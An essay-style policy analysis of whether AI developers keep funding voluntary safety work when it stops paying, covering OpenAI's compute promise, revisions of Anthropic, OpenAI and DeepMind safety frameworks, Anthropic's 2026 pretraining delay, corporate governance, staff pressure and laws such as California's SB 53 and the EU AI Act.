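Suppose the owners in the example want only profit. The table shows what they would spend in a year under each of the three outcomes.

| Outcome | Yearly spending | What could raise it |
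|---|---|---|
| Lasting advantage | $600 million, for as long as customers pay the premium | Owners who spend some of the extra profit on protecting outsiders |
| Commoditization | Perhaps $250 million, enough to meet customers' entry condition | Stricter customers or laws |
| Handicap | $200 million, the legal minimum | Owners with strong convictions and spare cash |

A lasting advantage gives the owners more money to spend on safety if they want to, but the last $400 million of safety spending still isn't profitable. Under commoditization, safety methods also get cheaper, so lower spending needn't mean less safety.

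If safety is a handicap, spare cash matters less than it seems to. Suppose the developer has $10 billion in the bank and loses $5 billion a year, including the $400 million of voluntary safety work. Its money will last two years, or about two months longer if it cancels that work. A developer short of money therefore gains little by firing its safety researchers. It gains more by releasing a model earlier, so it will probably break its promises to delay releases first.

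### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Developers disclose too little to test these predictions directly. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that it had more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full time. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their team working on the safety of very advanced AI had grown by 39% in 2023, but they didn't give its size. In his September essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a number either.

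A safety team's growth can hide a fall in its share of the company's staff. If the team grows by 40% a year while the rest of the company doubles every year, the team's share roughly halves in two years.

OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, though many people remember it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that point and so owed the team 20. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, it would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the team's 20 would be 1.3% of the total.

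The team doesn't seem to have received even its part of that amount. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised share. OpenAI could in principle still keep the promise by July 2027, but it has published no figures that outsiders could check.

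This case fits the view that voluntary safety work is a handicap. Customers weren't paying for research on future superhuman models, no law required it, and the computing power had profitable uses elsewhere. But the team lasted less than a year, and its leaders had also fallen out with management, so the case shows more about how weak the promise was than about how spending responds to profit.

### Promises that depend on rivals

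Safety frameworks give a better record, because developers publish each version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how Anthropic's policy came to depend on what its rivals do. The original 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

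OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

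A clause of this kind makes one developer's safeguards depend on its least careful rival. If a developer has five rivals, and each has a 10% chance in any year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. No developer seems to have publicly used its clause yet.

The main revisions of 2025 and 2026 were these.

| Revision | Removed or weakened | Added |
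|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Some measures now depend on what others do | Recommended security levels for each dangerous capability, and a plan for deceptive models |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | The duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion as a category of risk, and the rule against releasing models above "medium" risk | Misalignment in models used inside the company, and the clause about rivals |
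| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders | Nothing comparable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No comparable removal | Harmful manipulation, and models that resist shutdown |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The promise to pause, and the commitment to reach security against state-level thieves | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, and a promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards |
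| Anthropic, July 2026 | The right of all staff with regular clearance to read the full risk report | Public notice of every redaction |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. OpenAI's old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could already qualify as "medium" if the safeguards were good enough. Under the new framework, OpenAI classifies the model by its abilities and then judges whether the safeguards suffice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the new version clearly better, especially because it covers misaligned models inside the company. But the post also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

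OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, saying it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It said it would handle the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring use. For instance, it restricts the use of its models in political campaigns. In the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz finds the argument unconvincing.

The timing of Anthropic's change in May 2025 looks worse, because eight days before the company first applied its next level of security to a model, it narrowed the list of thieves that level had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded one. That may be right, but outsiders can't be sure why a company revised a standard just before it had to meet it.

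### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest revision on 24 February 2026. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards. The new version does not include that promise. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", which means the company withdrew its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

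Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it and could influence how staff interpreted doubtful test results. The new risk reports let Anthropic admit a danger without having to stop. Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favourably, particularly because they think the risk reports and public safety goals make Anthropic more transparent. They still expect it to make the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

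Anthropic kept a few commitments to delay, but they apply only to models that can largely automate AI research, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

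No developer is likely to gain a clear lead soon, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. All competitors are also unlikely to be careful soon, since xAI and DeepSeek both got an F in the July safety index.

The voluntary work hasn't stopped, though. Anthropic replaced some of its promises with public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this work on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Few customers pay for such a system. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but this is some evidence that a developer can drop a binding promise and still do the work.

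### Six weeks and three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. This may be the delay of more than a month that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus.

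Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It has paused the general release of new advanced models too, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause could be the most expensive measure if it lasts, because recent models bring in most of the company's revenue.

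If a month's delay costs 5% of one quarter's revenue, as guessed earlier, six weeks would cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion. The cost might be much lower if Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway, a possibility raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Outsiders can't check this. Part of the delay protects the company's own property, so only the rest is voluntary in the sense used here.

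Amodei calls a six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. In the model, at most about 7% of the 42 days carries through because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is on hold.

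If a developer delays a new model by six weeks, customers who want it have to wait that long and may buy a rival's instead. The delay has less effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, because that depends more on research as a whole, which hardly slows. This works against voluntary delays, since the developer could bear most of the cost while the public gains only a few days before those capabilities arrive.

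Another of Anthropic's measures may achieve more while requiring less of the company. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable, though it can still sell the model if it is ready. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. The delays add up because the wait applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay isn't longer because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

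Amodei proposes that a law should initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The gap between that and the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily roughly indicates how far it will go alone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

In its prospectus, Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors didn't seem alarmed when this happened. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Perhaps investors thought that a safer company was worth more, or that a six-week delay wouldn't matter. One morning's trading in a volatile new share is too little evidence to tell which, and investors might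 have reacted differently to a six-month delay.

Anthropic made these sacrifices after a quarter with an operating loss, though no rule required them. That counts against the idea that companies stop voluntary spending as soon as they stop making a profit. But Anthropic was also raising about $81 billion by selling shares, so it had plenty of spare cash.

### Founders, trustees and shareholders

Owners who believe in safety can keep paying for it after it stops being profitable, as long as nobody can remove them. Anthropic structured its stock market listing with this in mind. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost all matters other than electing the majority of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects that majority, and public shareholders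 can't outvote the trust or the founders' company.

Founder control preserves the founders' priorities, whether or not those include safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, controls SpaceX and with it xAI. Meta and xAI both scored far below Anthropic in the safety index. The Anthropic founders' control also ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

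Their beliefs don't always favour caution either. In his November essay, Amodei argues that Anthropic can influence other developers more strongly when it leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who accepts this argument can justify spending less on safety today to keep the lead. Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives can worsen the risks, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently in the lead.

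Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained some power over safety decisions. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. It must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the safety policy, and the trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended.

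OpenAI relies on a different arrangement, in which a non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. Under terms OpenAI agreed with officials in Delaware and California in 2025, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The weak point is that the directors also decide what the mission requires, and they could conclude that humanity is safest if OpenAI builds the most powerful AI first.

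Public shareholders can put pressure on a developer even without votes. Developers pay their staff partly in shares, so if the share price falls, they have to offer more shares to keep people. They may also need to sell new shares to buy computing power. A developer that wants to raise $20 billion must sell 200 million shares at $100, but about 222 million at $90, which dilutes the founders' stake more. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may put safety ahead of profit, but only its shareholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance.

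### Staff who can leave

Safety spending can also pay for itself by attracting researchers. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If 500 researchers would each accept $200,000 a year less to work for a developer they consider responsible, the savings would pay for $100 million of safety work a year, even if customers paid nothing extra for it.

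Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. Researchers can also reward only what they can see. Most employees would notice if a developer dissolved its alignment team, but they might not notice if the team got half the computing power it needed.

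Employees can threaten to leave as well. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Deutscher (2026) covered the reaction in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. Within days, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown. He may have been planning it for months, so we can't tell whether the resignation influenced him. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

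A resignation hurts the company most when it happens. Afterwards, the company has one fewer person arguing for safety, and if the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will be easier to satisfy on safety. Many also own shares, and someone with $5 million of stock loses $500,000 if a safety delay lowers the price by 10%.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest staff campaign so far, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask their employers to slow down alone, and wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Staff may also lose influence as models take over more of the research, because a developer that needs fewer researchers has less reason to care what they think.

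### The legal minimum

Voluntary safety spending can continue after it stops being profitable if it becomes compulsory. Safety frameworks began as promises, and Williams and Freund note that these frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once a law requires a practice, a developer can't drop it to save money, and its rivals have to pay for it too.

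California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. But the law doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. A developer writes its own framework and may weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of what a six-week delay might cost Anthropic.

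The EU's rules have stronger penalties. Developers may sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to set limits on acceptable risk in advance and not to proceed if a model exceeds them. Fines under the act can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, which is enough to make a delay of a few weeks cheaper than the fine. Most of the leading American developers, including xAI, signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. But here too the developer sets the limits, so regulators have to be able to recognise a limit that is too loose.

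Developers have also begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and which counts as its official framework under the Californian law. It kept its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. This separation makes it easier to see which work is voluntary. It probably also lets a developer abandon a promise in the voluntary document without violating its duty to follow the official framework.

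A federal law could raise the minimum or lower it, depending on whether it overrides stricter state laws. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If Congress required the 60-day wait he proposes, Anthropic would no longer have to choose between its 14-day wait and keeping up with OpenAI, because both companies would have to wait.
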